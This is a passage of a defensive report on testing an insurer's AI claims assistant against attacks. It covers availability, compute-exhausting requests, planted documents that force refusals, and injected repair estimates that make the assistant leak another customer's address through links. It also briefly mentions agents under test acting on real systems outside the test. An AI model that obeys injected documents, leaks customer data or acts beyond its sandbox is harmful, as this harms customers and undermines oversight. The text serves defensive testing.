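With the highest cap, hostile requests took 20.7 per cent of the computing time even when they made up only 1 per cent of all requests. The falls in the number of ordinary requests served are somewhat overstated, because replacing 10 per cent of ordinary requests with hostile ones would reduce their number by 10 per cent even if the hostile ones took no more computing time. A better test would keep the ordinary traffic constant and add the hostile requests to it.

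Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. Their server used continuous batching, which means it worked on many requests at once and admitted a new one whenever another finished. The long, hostile requests occupied their own places but did not block the others. With 16 requests running together, legitimate users waited only about 3 to 6 per cent longer for a reply to begin, even when half to three-quarters of all requests were hostile.

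This protection fails when memory runs out. The server stores intermediate results for every unfinished reply, and the store grows with each token. The researchers' own attack filled this memory and then kept it near the limit. As a result, new requests had to wait, and the server repeatedly interrupted replies and later redid some of the work. Replies took 75 to 742 times as long as normal to begin.

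The results differ largely because the servers ran differently. Wang and colleagues' mathematical argument for the protection assumes that the server has free memory and, with 16 places, is less than 94 per cent busy. Zhou and colleagues ran 25 queries at a time, and their attack roughly halved the speed of a legitimate workload on the same machine, with memory use peaking at 35 to 74 per cent. A tester should therefore use the same serving software, memory and batch size as the live service, and test at its busiest hour.

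The insurer rents its language model and can't inspect the provider's servers. The insurer's capacity of a million tokens a minute may be the quota in its contract. If so, hostile requests would use up the quota, and the provider would reject the insurer's other requests even if it had idle servers.

### Content that causes refusals

An attacker can also deny service with little effort by making the system refuse to answer. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) tested this by adding a single "blocker" document to a database from which a language model retrieved text. The document was designed to make the model decline to answer one question, although the other retrieved documents contained the answer. The system retrieved the blocker for its target question more than 97 per cent of the time and never for unrelated ones. Models with higher scores on existing safety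 measures tended to be more vulnerable, partly because the attack exploits their readiness to refuse.

Other attacks exploit the safeguards themselves. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) describes an attack in which retrieved text draws the model's attention to a forbidden request, so the model refuses the user's harmless one. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes how attackers can use false alarms from safety filters to block legitimate users, and recommends testing filters for such errors.

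In one scenario on the insurer's list, text from an old claim, now in the case notes, makes the assistant refuse to answer. The tester asks 50 legitimate questions that should retrieve the notes, first without the hostile text and then with it. If the assistant answers 48 without the text and 20 of those 48 with it, the attack has blocked 28 of 48 answers, or 58 per cent. If those 50 questions were part of a day's traffic of 10,000, the overall refusal rate would rise by less than 0.3 percentage points, so a test with randomly chosen questions would probably miss the attack.

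The test oracle must recognise other non-answers as well as safety refusals. Shafran and colleagues tried to make the model reply that it lacked information, that an answer would be unsafe, or that an answer would be misleading. A program that searches only for "I cannot help with that" would count "the documents do not say" as a normal answer.

### Availability metrics

Five metrics cover most of these attacks:

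| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| Cost amplification | Cost of a hostile request / cost of a typical request |
| 99th-percentile latency | Time within which 99 per cent of legitimate requests finish |
| Completion rate | Share of legitimate requests that get a usable answer within a set time |
| Money spent per attacker request | (Bill under attack − bill for the same legitimate traffic alone) / number of hostile requests |
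| Recovery time | Time from the last hostile request until latency and completion rate are back in their normal range |

In the insurer's example, cost amplification is 20,000 / 500 = 40. Some papers use "amplification" for a different ratio. Liu and colleagues report an amplification of 286.7, which is the length of the output divided by the length of the attacker's request. Their attack used six to seven times as many tokens as ordinary requests.

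If output costs 10 euros per million tokens, each hostile request costs the insurer 0.20 euros, and 25 such requests a minute cost 7,200 euros a day. If a service automatically rents more servers when it gets busy, the bill may be the only sign of an attack. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to tool-using agents, calls this kind of attack "denial of wallet". The tester should also estimate what the attacker pays, which may be almost nothing with a free account or a fixed subscription.

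Average latency is a poor guide to availability. Suppose 970 of 1,000 legitimate requests take two seconds and 30 take a minute. The average is 3.7 seconds, which may seem tolerable, but the 99th percentile is 60 seconds. If the service abandons requests after 30 seconds and logs only completed ones, the average is two seconds, the same as on a normal day. Refusals can lower the average further. If the service refuses 300 of the 1,000 requests in half a second each and answers the rest in two seconds, the average falls to 1.55 seconds.

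The tester should calculate latency for legitimate requests only, count abandoned ones as failures, and check that the answers are usable. Estimating the 99th percentile of latency takes plenty of data, because only ten of every 1,000 requests lie beyond it.

### Running the test

The test needs a separate copy of the service, with a spending limit, and has five stages:

1. **Baseline.** Run legitimate traffic alone, at the average and the busiest rates, with a realistic mix of short and long tasks.
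2. **Mixed traffic.** Keep the legitimate traffic constant and add a few hostile requests. In a separate run, add the same number of ordinary requests instead, to show how much of the effect comes from the content.
3. **Rising hostile share.** Increase the hostile requests in steps, for example from 0.5 to 1, 2, 5 and 10 per cent of the legitimate number. Let the service return to normal between steps.
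4. **Limits off and on.** Repeat the steps without any limits, then with each limit alone, then with all of them.
5. **Recovery.** Stop the hostile requests, continue the legitimate ones, and time the return to normal.

The test program must send requests on a fixed schedule, because real customers keep arriving even when the service slows down. If the program waits for each reply before sending the next request, it sends fewer requests as the service slows, which reduces the load just when the test should be straining the service.

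Each step also has to last long enough for a queue to build up. This table shows the effect of 25 hostile requests a minute for ten minutes, assuming that the assistant serves requests in order and nobody gives up or tries again:

| Legitimate requests a minute | Total demand, tokens a minute | Queue after ten minutes | Wait for a new request | Time to clear the queue after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
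| 800 | 900,000 | None | None | None |
| 1,200 | 1,100,000 | 1 million tokens | 1 minute | 2.5 minutes |
| 1,800 | 1,400,000 | 4 million tokens | 4 minutes | 40 minutes |

In the last row, the queue grows by 400,000 tokens a minute. After the attack, legitimate requests still take 900,000 of the million tokens available each minute, leaving only 100,000 to reduce the queue. The attack therefore causes 40 minutes of further delay at a busy time, although the same attack is harmless at a quiet one. Recovery takes even longer if customers resend their requests when they get no response.

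### What limits achieve and what they cost

An output cap is the simplest limit. With 1,800 legitimate requests a minute, the assistant has 100,000 tokens a minute to spare. The table adds an invented estimate of how many legitimate replies each cap would cut short, and ignores the tokens saved by doing so:

| Cap on each reply | Tokens used by 25 hostile requests | Total demand | Legitimate replies cut short each minute |
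|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500,000 | 1,400,000 | 0 |
| 8,000 | 200,000 | 1,100,000 | 9 |
| 4,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 36 |
| 2,000 | 50,000 | 950,000 | 90 |

Only the lowest cap leaves any spare capacity, but it spoils the replies of 90 customers a minute, even when no one is attacking. It raises the number of hostile requests needed to use up the spare capacity from five a minute to 50, which a determined attacker might still manage. Liu and colleagues argue that low caps are often impractical for reasoning models because they cut off legitimate long answers, but their server test did not measure how often this happened.

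A timeout limits time instead of tokens. If the assistant generates 50 tokens a second, a reply of 20,000 tokens takes 400 seconds, and a 60-second timeout stops it after 3,000. The tester should check that the model stops too. If only the customer's browser times out, the model may keep generating while the customer resends the request. A timeout that includes time in the queue can also reject legitimate requests that would have taken only a few seconds to answer.

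With a quota of 40,000 tokens an hour per account, an attacker who sends 25 hostile requests a minute needs 750 accounts. But a busy garage that sends 100 ordinary requests in an hour needs 50,000 tokens and would be locked out. Quotas work especially badly when the hostile text is in a document, because the tokens count against the innocent customer who uploads it, and two such documents would use up that customer's quota.

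OWASP also recommends limiting total use, to catch attacks spread over many accounts. The tester should find out what happens when the service reaches that limit, because an attacker who uses up the total locks out everybody. OWASP warns that rate limits may not suit systems such as emergency dispatch or medical triage, where blocking a request could do more harm than processing one that uses a lot of computing resources.

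For agents, the limits should cover the whole task, including retries. Zhou and colleagues found that limits on tokens and tool calls kept the cost down but did not stop the attack, which mostly used as much as the limits allowed.

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compares agents on simulated customer-service tasks, such as changing airline bookings, with and without a system that gives each part of a task a fixed token budget and all retries a single shared reserve. Without an attack, the budgets made almost no difference overall. With the Qwen model, the agent completed 76 per cent of tasks and used about 180,000 tokens per task either way. On telecoms tasks, however, the agent with budgets completed 84 per cent, compared with 87 per cent without them, and used 9 per cent more tokens.

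The budgets worked very well against tools that returned huge amounts of text. At the largest output size, they cut token use by 76.9 per cent, from 912,800 per task, while completion fell by three percentage points. They worked much less well against repeated insertions of unwanted text that stayed in the agent's context. At the highest intensity, token use fell from 274,700 to 212,800 per task, but completion fell from 57 to 43 per cent. Dividing tokens by completion rate gives about 482,000 tokens per completed task without budgets and 495,000 with them, so the operator's bill would be smaller only because fewer customers' tasks were completed.

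The insurer's acceptance criterion should therefore apply to the service with its limits on, both during an attack and on a normal day. For an attack of 25 hostile requests a minute at the busiest hour, it might require that 99 per cent of legitimate requests finish within 30 seconds, at least 97 per cent get a usable answer, and the service recovers within five minutes. On a normal day, the limits should not lower the completion rate by more than one percentage point. The 2,000-token cap would fail this condition because it cuts short 90 of 1,800 replies, or 5 per cent.

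## Testing the deployed system and deciding whether it passes

When a customer uploads a repair estimate, the document filter, the assistant, the database permissions and the usage limits all affect what happens. The insurer therefore has to test them together before deciding whether the claims service is good enough to use.

### Why a model's result may not hold for the system

ETSI's technical report on security testing, the source of the coverage criteria described earlier, covers only machine-learning components. It says testers must also check how a component works with the rest of the system, but leaves that outside its scope.

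A system can be weaker than its parts. If the filter reads the text stored in a PDF and the assistant reads a picture of the page, instructions drawn as a picture get past the filter. A developer may also test a classifier at full numerical precision and then run it on cheaper chips that round the numbers. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025) warns that this can affect robustness, and recommends checking that the network still meets its thresholds. A system can also be stronger than its model, for example if the service compresses each photograph and destroys some of the claimant's fine retouching.

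Multiplying the failure rates of separate components does not reliably predict the failure rate of the whole system. Suppose the filter alone misses 10 of 200 hostile estimates (5 per cent) and the assistant alone obeys 60 of the 200 (30 per cent). Multiplying the rates gives 1.5 per cent, or three estimates. But the ten that the filter misses may be the ones that read most like ordinary business letters, and the assistant may obey eight of them. The true rate is then 4 per cent, and a garage that finds one of the eight can reuse it.

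### Testing with each defence off and on

To learn what each defence contributes, the tester runs the same scenario with different combinations of defences. The claims service has the document filter and the limit on database access from the earlier tests. Suppose it also removes outside links and image addresses from the assistant's replies. These invented results are for 50 hostile estimates:

| Document filter | Database limit | Link removal | Estimates that query another customer's record | Estimates that send data to the garage | Ordinary tasks completed |
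|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Off | 38 | 6 | 94% |
| On | Off | Off | 17 | 1 | 83% |
| Off | On | Off | 0 | 0 | 92% |
| Off | Off | On | 38 | 0 | 93% |
| On | On | Off | 0 | 0 | 81% |
| On | Off | On | 17 | 0 | 82% |
| Off | On | On | 0 | 0 | 91% |
| On | On | On | 0 | 0 | 80% |

A tester who ran only the configuration in the last row would see that the service is secure but not know why. Removing links stops the data from reaching the garage, but the assistant still fetches the records, so they could leak if somebody finds another way to get them out. The database limit stops the assistant from fetching them. Once it is on, the filter adds no protection in this scenario and lowers the task completion rate by 11 percentage points. The insurer might still keep the filter if it prevents false statements about inspections, but checking that requires a similar table for that scenario.

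Six defences can be combined in 64 ways, compared with eight for three defences. The tester can run 14 of these configurations instead of all 64, covering the system with no defences, each defence alone, all six together, and all but one in turn. The attacker should adapt to each configuration, as in the earlier adaptive tests.

The tester should also make each defence fail the way it might fail in use. If a very long document makes the filter time out, the service may pass the document on unchecked, which threatens integrity, or reject it, which threatens availability. An attacker can choose the length of the document, so the insurer needs to know which of these happens.

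### When to use a copy of the system

Tests that switch off defences, slow the service or try to extract records should be run on a copy of the system with invented customers and no access to real payments. The copy needs its own account with the language-model provider, because a test that sends requests that use a lot of computation could otherwise exhaust the live service's quota and lock out real customers.

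A copy of an agent should also have no route to the internet. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic each disclosed incidents in which AI agents being tested had acted on real systems outside the test.

The network should block outside connections, because an agent may ignore an instruction to stay offline. For the claims assistant, the only exception is the connection to the provider's model. The tester also needs a dummy website inside the copy to stand in for the garage's. Without one, the image whose address carries the leaked data would fail to load, and the test would record no leak.

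Some checks are possible only on the live service. The tester can send the same harmless inputs to the live service and the copy to confirm that both have the same versions, limits and permissions. With the advance agreement of the operations team's manager, the tester can also run a small attack on an invented customer's record to see whether the alarm goes off and how long the staff take to respond.

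### Which changes call for a new test

A result describes the version that the tester attacked. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European standard EN 304 223, recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. Smaller changes can matter as much:

| Change | What it may affect | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
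| Model (new version, retraining or further tuning) | Any of the three properties | All that involve the model |
| System prompt | What the assistant obeys and refuses, and how much it writes | Prompt injection, refusals, costly requests |
| Tool or permission | What an attacker can do after a successful injection | Injection aimed at the new tool, planted secrets, chains of tool calls |
| Data source | Who can write text that the assistant reads | Injection through that source, planted secrets, forced refusals |
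| Filter or usage limit | Which attacks get through and which honest users it blocks | Adaptive attacks on the filter, false alarms, response times |
| Newly published attack | What attackers know, though the system is the same | Every scenario in which the attack could work |

The provider of a rented model may change it without changing its name, so the insurer should ask for a fixed version and advance notice of changes. ETSI recommends that developers give operators previews and numbered versions of their interfaces, and keep a log of changes to system prompts. With that log, a tester can trace a rise in successful attacks to one edited sentence in the prompt.

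A short repeat test for the claims service could contain:

- every stored attack that has ever succeeded, to find old weaknesses that have returned
- 50 ordinary tasks, to find new refusals and errors
- the search for planted markers in every output channel
- ten minutes of costly requests at the busiest hour's level of traffic
- one day of adaptive attacks aimed at whatever changed.

If an attack succeeds in the short test or a result gets clearly worse, the tester runs the full test for that property. Otherwise, the short test supports keeping the earlier verdict, but it has too few trials to justify a new one. Small edits to a prompt can also add up to a large change, so the insurer should repeat the full test at fixed intervals, perhaps twice a year, even if no single change seemed to require it.

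### What monitoring adds

Monitoring shows what real attackers try, including attacks that testers may not have thought of. ETSI requires operators to log system and user actions, and recommends analysing the logs for anomalies and gradual changes in behaviour. ISO/IEC says organisations should regularly collect representative data from use and check it against the thresholds from the original test, and do so more often where the risk is higher.

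For the claims service, warning signs include many near-identical photographs from one account, a jump in tokens per document, and a cluster of refusals on claims from one garage. Fast detection also limits the damage. A leak that exposes five customers a day will have exposed 150 if it is found after 30 days, but only five if it is found after one day.

Monitoring can't measure the attack success rate, because unnoticed attacks aren't counted. A month without alerts may mean that the defences work, that nobody attacked, or that the alerting system is broken.

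### Setting thresholds from tolerable harm

The acceptance criterion for a scenario should follow from the harm that its owner can tolerate. For financial losses, the calculation is:

Highest acceptable success rate = tolerable loss a year / (attacks a year × loss per successful attack)

Suppose the insurer pays 800 euros more for moderate damage than for minor damage, expects 500 claimants a year to retouch a photograph, and can tolerate losing 60,000 euros a year to them. The highest acceptable success rate for these attempts is 60,000 / (500 × 800) = 15 per cent. In the earlier test, outsiders succeeded on 26 per cent of photographs. That rate would cost the insurer 104,000 euros a year, so the classifier fails.

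To allow for sampling error, the insurer can require the upper limit of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval to be below 15 per cent. At most 47 of 400 photographs may then succeed, just under 12 per cent. The number of attacks is the least reliable figure in the calculation. A trick that works will attract imitators, and if 1,000 claimants try, the acceptable rate halves to 7.5 per cent.

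The insurer can also change the service instead of the classifier. If staff check a random two-thirds of the photographs graded moderate and spot every retouched one among them, the 26 per cent falls to just under 9 per cent. The test should then include the staff, because they may miss some retouched photographs.

Money is a poor measure of harm when the assistant gives someone's address to a violent former partner. The insurer therefore accepts no confirmed leak, and uses expected frequencies only to decide how many tests to run. If it expects 20 hostile estimates a year and wants to average less than one leak in ten years, the success rate must be below 0.1 / 20 = 0.5 per cent. Showing this takes 598 different hostile estimates without a success. The real risk could still be higher, since an attacker who finds a document that works will send more than 20.

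The harm from an attack on availability depends on how many people go without an answer and what they need it for. The insurer's criterion allows 3 per cent of requests to fail during an attack. At 1,800 requests a minute, that is 54 customers a minute, or 540 in a ten-minute attack. Most of them can ask about their repair bill again later, but the same failure rate would be intolerable for an ambulance service.

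### A scorecard for the claims service

Suppose the insurer retrains the classifier, limits database access and repeats the affected tests. For each measure, the score is the percentage of cases in which the service did what it should:

| Property | Measure | Result | Criterion | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Retouched photographs that the classifier grades moderate | 44 of 400 | At most 47 | 89.0 | Pass |
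| Integrity | Estimates that make the assistant report a false inspection | 1 of 50 | At most 2 | 98.0 | Pass |
| Confidentiality | Hostile estimates that disclose another customer's data | 1 of 598 | None | 99.8 | **Fail** |
| Confidentiality | Training photographs that an outsider identifies, at 0.1% false positives | 0.32% | At most 0.5% | 99.7 | Pass |
| Availability | Requests that get a usable answer during an attack | 98% | At least 97% | 98.0 | Pass |
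| Normal use | Ordinary tasks completed | 92% | At least 90% | 92.0 | Pass |

The average score is 96.1 out of 100, but the service isn't safe to use. The leak involved a claim with two policyholders. The database limit let the assistant read everything attached to the claim, and a hostile estimate made it give one driver the other's home address. Anyone who has an accident with a stranger could try the same attack.

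The failed measure has the highest score in the table. Fixing the leak would raise the average by only 0.03 points, while completing 94 per cent of ordinary tasks instead of 92 would raise it by 0.33. Giving the failed measure more weight doesn't help. If the insurer weights it ten times as heavily as each of the others because confidentiality matters most, the average rises to 98.3.

The service should pass only if it meets every criterion, and the report should give the results for each property separately. Averaging the results would let a good result on one measure make up for a bad one on another, but faster replies don't compensate a driver whose address leaked. ISO/IEC applies a similar rule within a single network, requiring testers to judge each part of the range of intended inputs against its own threshold.

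After fixing the permissions, the insurer has to repeat the injection and planted-secret tests, with many more claims involving two policyholders. If managers decide to launch without the fix, the verdict should still be "fail", and the report should record who accepted the risk and why.

### Defences that help one property and harm another

Some defences improve one row of the scorecard but worsen another. Owotogbe and colleagues write that making a system more robust can reduce its accuracy, efficiency, explainability, fairness, privacy or usability, and can raise its cost.

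Filters and refusals are the most familiar case. An attacker can exploit the document filter's false alarms by adding a suspicious phrase to a competing garage's invoice template, so that the filter rejects that garage's documents. Automatic account suspension has the same weakness if a third party's document can trigger it.

Other conflicts are less obvious. If a classifier uses randomised smoothing with 1,000 noisy copies, every photograph needs about 1,000 times as much computation, so a flood of uploads does far more damage. Adversarial training can make membership inference easier, because the classifier learns to give the same grade to close variants of each training photograph. In the scorecard, the share of training photographs that an outsider could identify rose from 0.25 to 0.32 per cent after retraining. That rise could be due to chance, but the tester saw it only because they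 repeated the test.

Logs help investigators trace an attack, but the earlier test found more customers' data in them than anywhere else. The insurer needs to limit who can read the logs and how long it keeps them.

All the results on a scorecard must come from the same configuration. A system with a strict filter might meet the integrity criterion but complete only 83 per cent of ordinary tasks, while the same system with a mild filter might complete 91 per cent but fail on integrity. A scorecard that combined the integrity pass with the 91 per cent would show a result that neither configuration achieved.

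### What Article 15 requires, and from when

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. They must also resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoning, adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks. Providers must declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but the Article does not require them to declare how the system performs under attack.

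*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that "robustness" in Article 15 concerns accidental errors and faults, while deliberate attacks fall under "cybersecurity". Under the Act, what researchers call adversarial robustness is therefore mostly a matter of cybersecurity. The paper also notes that the Article applies to whole systems, whereas researchers mostly study models. A provider who submits only a model's robust accuracy may therefore have left the rest of the system untested, and may have reported a cybersecurity result as evidence of robustness.

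The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk systems now apply from these dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as systems for education, employment or law enforcement
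- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

Annex III includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not motor claims handling, so the insurer's service is probably not high-risk. For high-risk systems, Owotogbe and colleagues put the maximum fine for a provider's breach at 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

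### Standards and official guidance

ETSI EN 304 223 addresses attacks more directly than the other standards. It requires developers to test every model, application and system before release, and operators to test before deployment. The insurer is both, since it built the classifier and runs the service. The standard also requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions it needs, which would have prevented most of the damage in the insurer's injection tests. It recommends that testers be independent and have skills relevant to the system. It sets no metrics or thresholds, so two operators could both comply after tests of very different strength.

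Only following a harmonised standard, one that the EU has published for that purpose, creates a legal presumption that a system complies with the AI Act. Following EN 304 223 doesn't. The European Parliament reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had completed one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

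The unfinished standards include prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, expects it to become the basic standard for assessing both (*Companies developing compliance with requirements*, 2025). Because the Act treats attacks as a cybersecurity matter, providers shouldn't assume that a robustness standard will cover attacks. The December 2025 version of ISO/IEC 24029-3, on neural networks, was also a draft for comment, and it covers adversarial robustness only briefly.

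The Spanish guide isn't binding. In one of its examples, a system detects false reports, and the tester randomly changes 5 per cent of the words in each report to check whether the classification stays the same. This is a reasonable test for accidental variation, but an attacker would choose the words that most affect the classification, so a good result is weak evidence of security.

The *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025), from Germany's federal cybersecurity office (BSI), is meant for banks and insurers throughout the EU. It contains test criteria, suggested methods and tools, and a process for applying them. *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (2025), from the German financial regulator BaFin, is non-binding guidance for financial firms on the IT risks of AI and includes a section on testing. According to a summary on Mondaq,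 firms should manage these risks, including deliberate attacks, under DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance. DORA already applies to insurers, so an insurer can't ignore attacks on an AI system just because the AI Act doesn't class the system as high-risk.

### Whether rules should set the numbers

None of these laws and standards specifies whether the insurer can accept a 15 per cent success rate for retouched photographs. Tamponi and colleagues argue that such vagueness leaves providers too much to interpret and invites arbitrary choices. A provider could run one weak attack, set a generous threshold and call the result appropriate, while a competitor that tested more rigorously would report worse figures.

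A single pass threshold for all systems would make little sense. Tamponi and colleagues stress that the right test depends on the use, the data and the model. A video filter for children should block some harmless videos rather than let a harmful one through, while a shop may accept false alarms to catch most shoplifters. A fixed threshold would also go out of date when someone published a better attack, and developers might train their systems to pass the specified test.

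They propose several layers of guidance. General standards would define terms and principles, and standards for each field would identify its main risks and suitable methods. A public collection of benchmarks and practices would supplement these standards, and providers could add new methods without waiting for a standard to change. The insurer could then compare its threshold with those of other insurers.

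Rules could also be stricter about method without fixing the threshold itself. They could require every provider to state the attacker's knowledge and budget, the number of targets and attempts, and the harm calculation behind each threshold. A regulator could then challenge the insurer's estimate of 500 fraudulent claimants, which it could not do if the report gave only the 15 per cent figure. The ISO/IEC draft does some of this by requiring organisations to set thresholds in advance and justify them.

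In October 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues published a study of what a robustness audit should cover. They derived 43 requirements from 74 publications, selected from 2,890, and asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement. The practitioners agreed or strongly agreed in 81.2 per cent of the 5,504 ratings. The researchers classed 41 requirements as strongly supported and the other two as supported.

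The practitioners also submitted 586 substantive comments, which led the researchers to add a 44th requirement, covering external components and suppliers. This requirement matters most to a company that rents its language model, but it has no ratings because it was added after the survey. High agreement is weak evidence that the requirements are useful, since few professionals would object to a requirement that sounds sensible when someone else pays for the audit. Nobody has yet tested whether the requirements lead to better verdicts in real audits.
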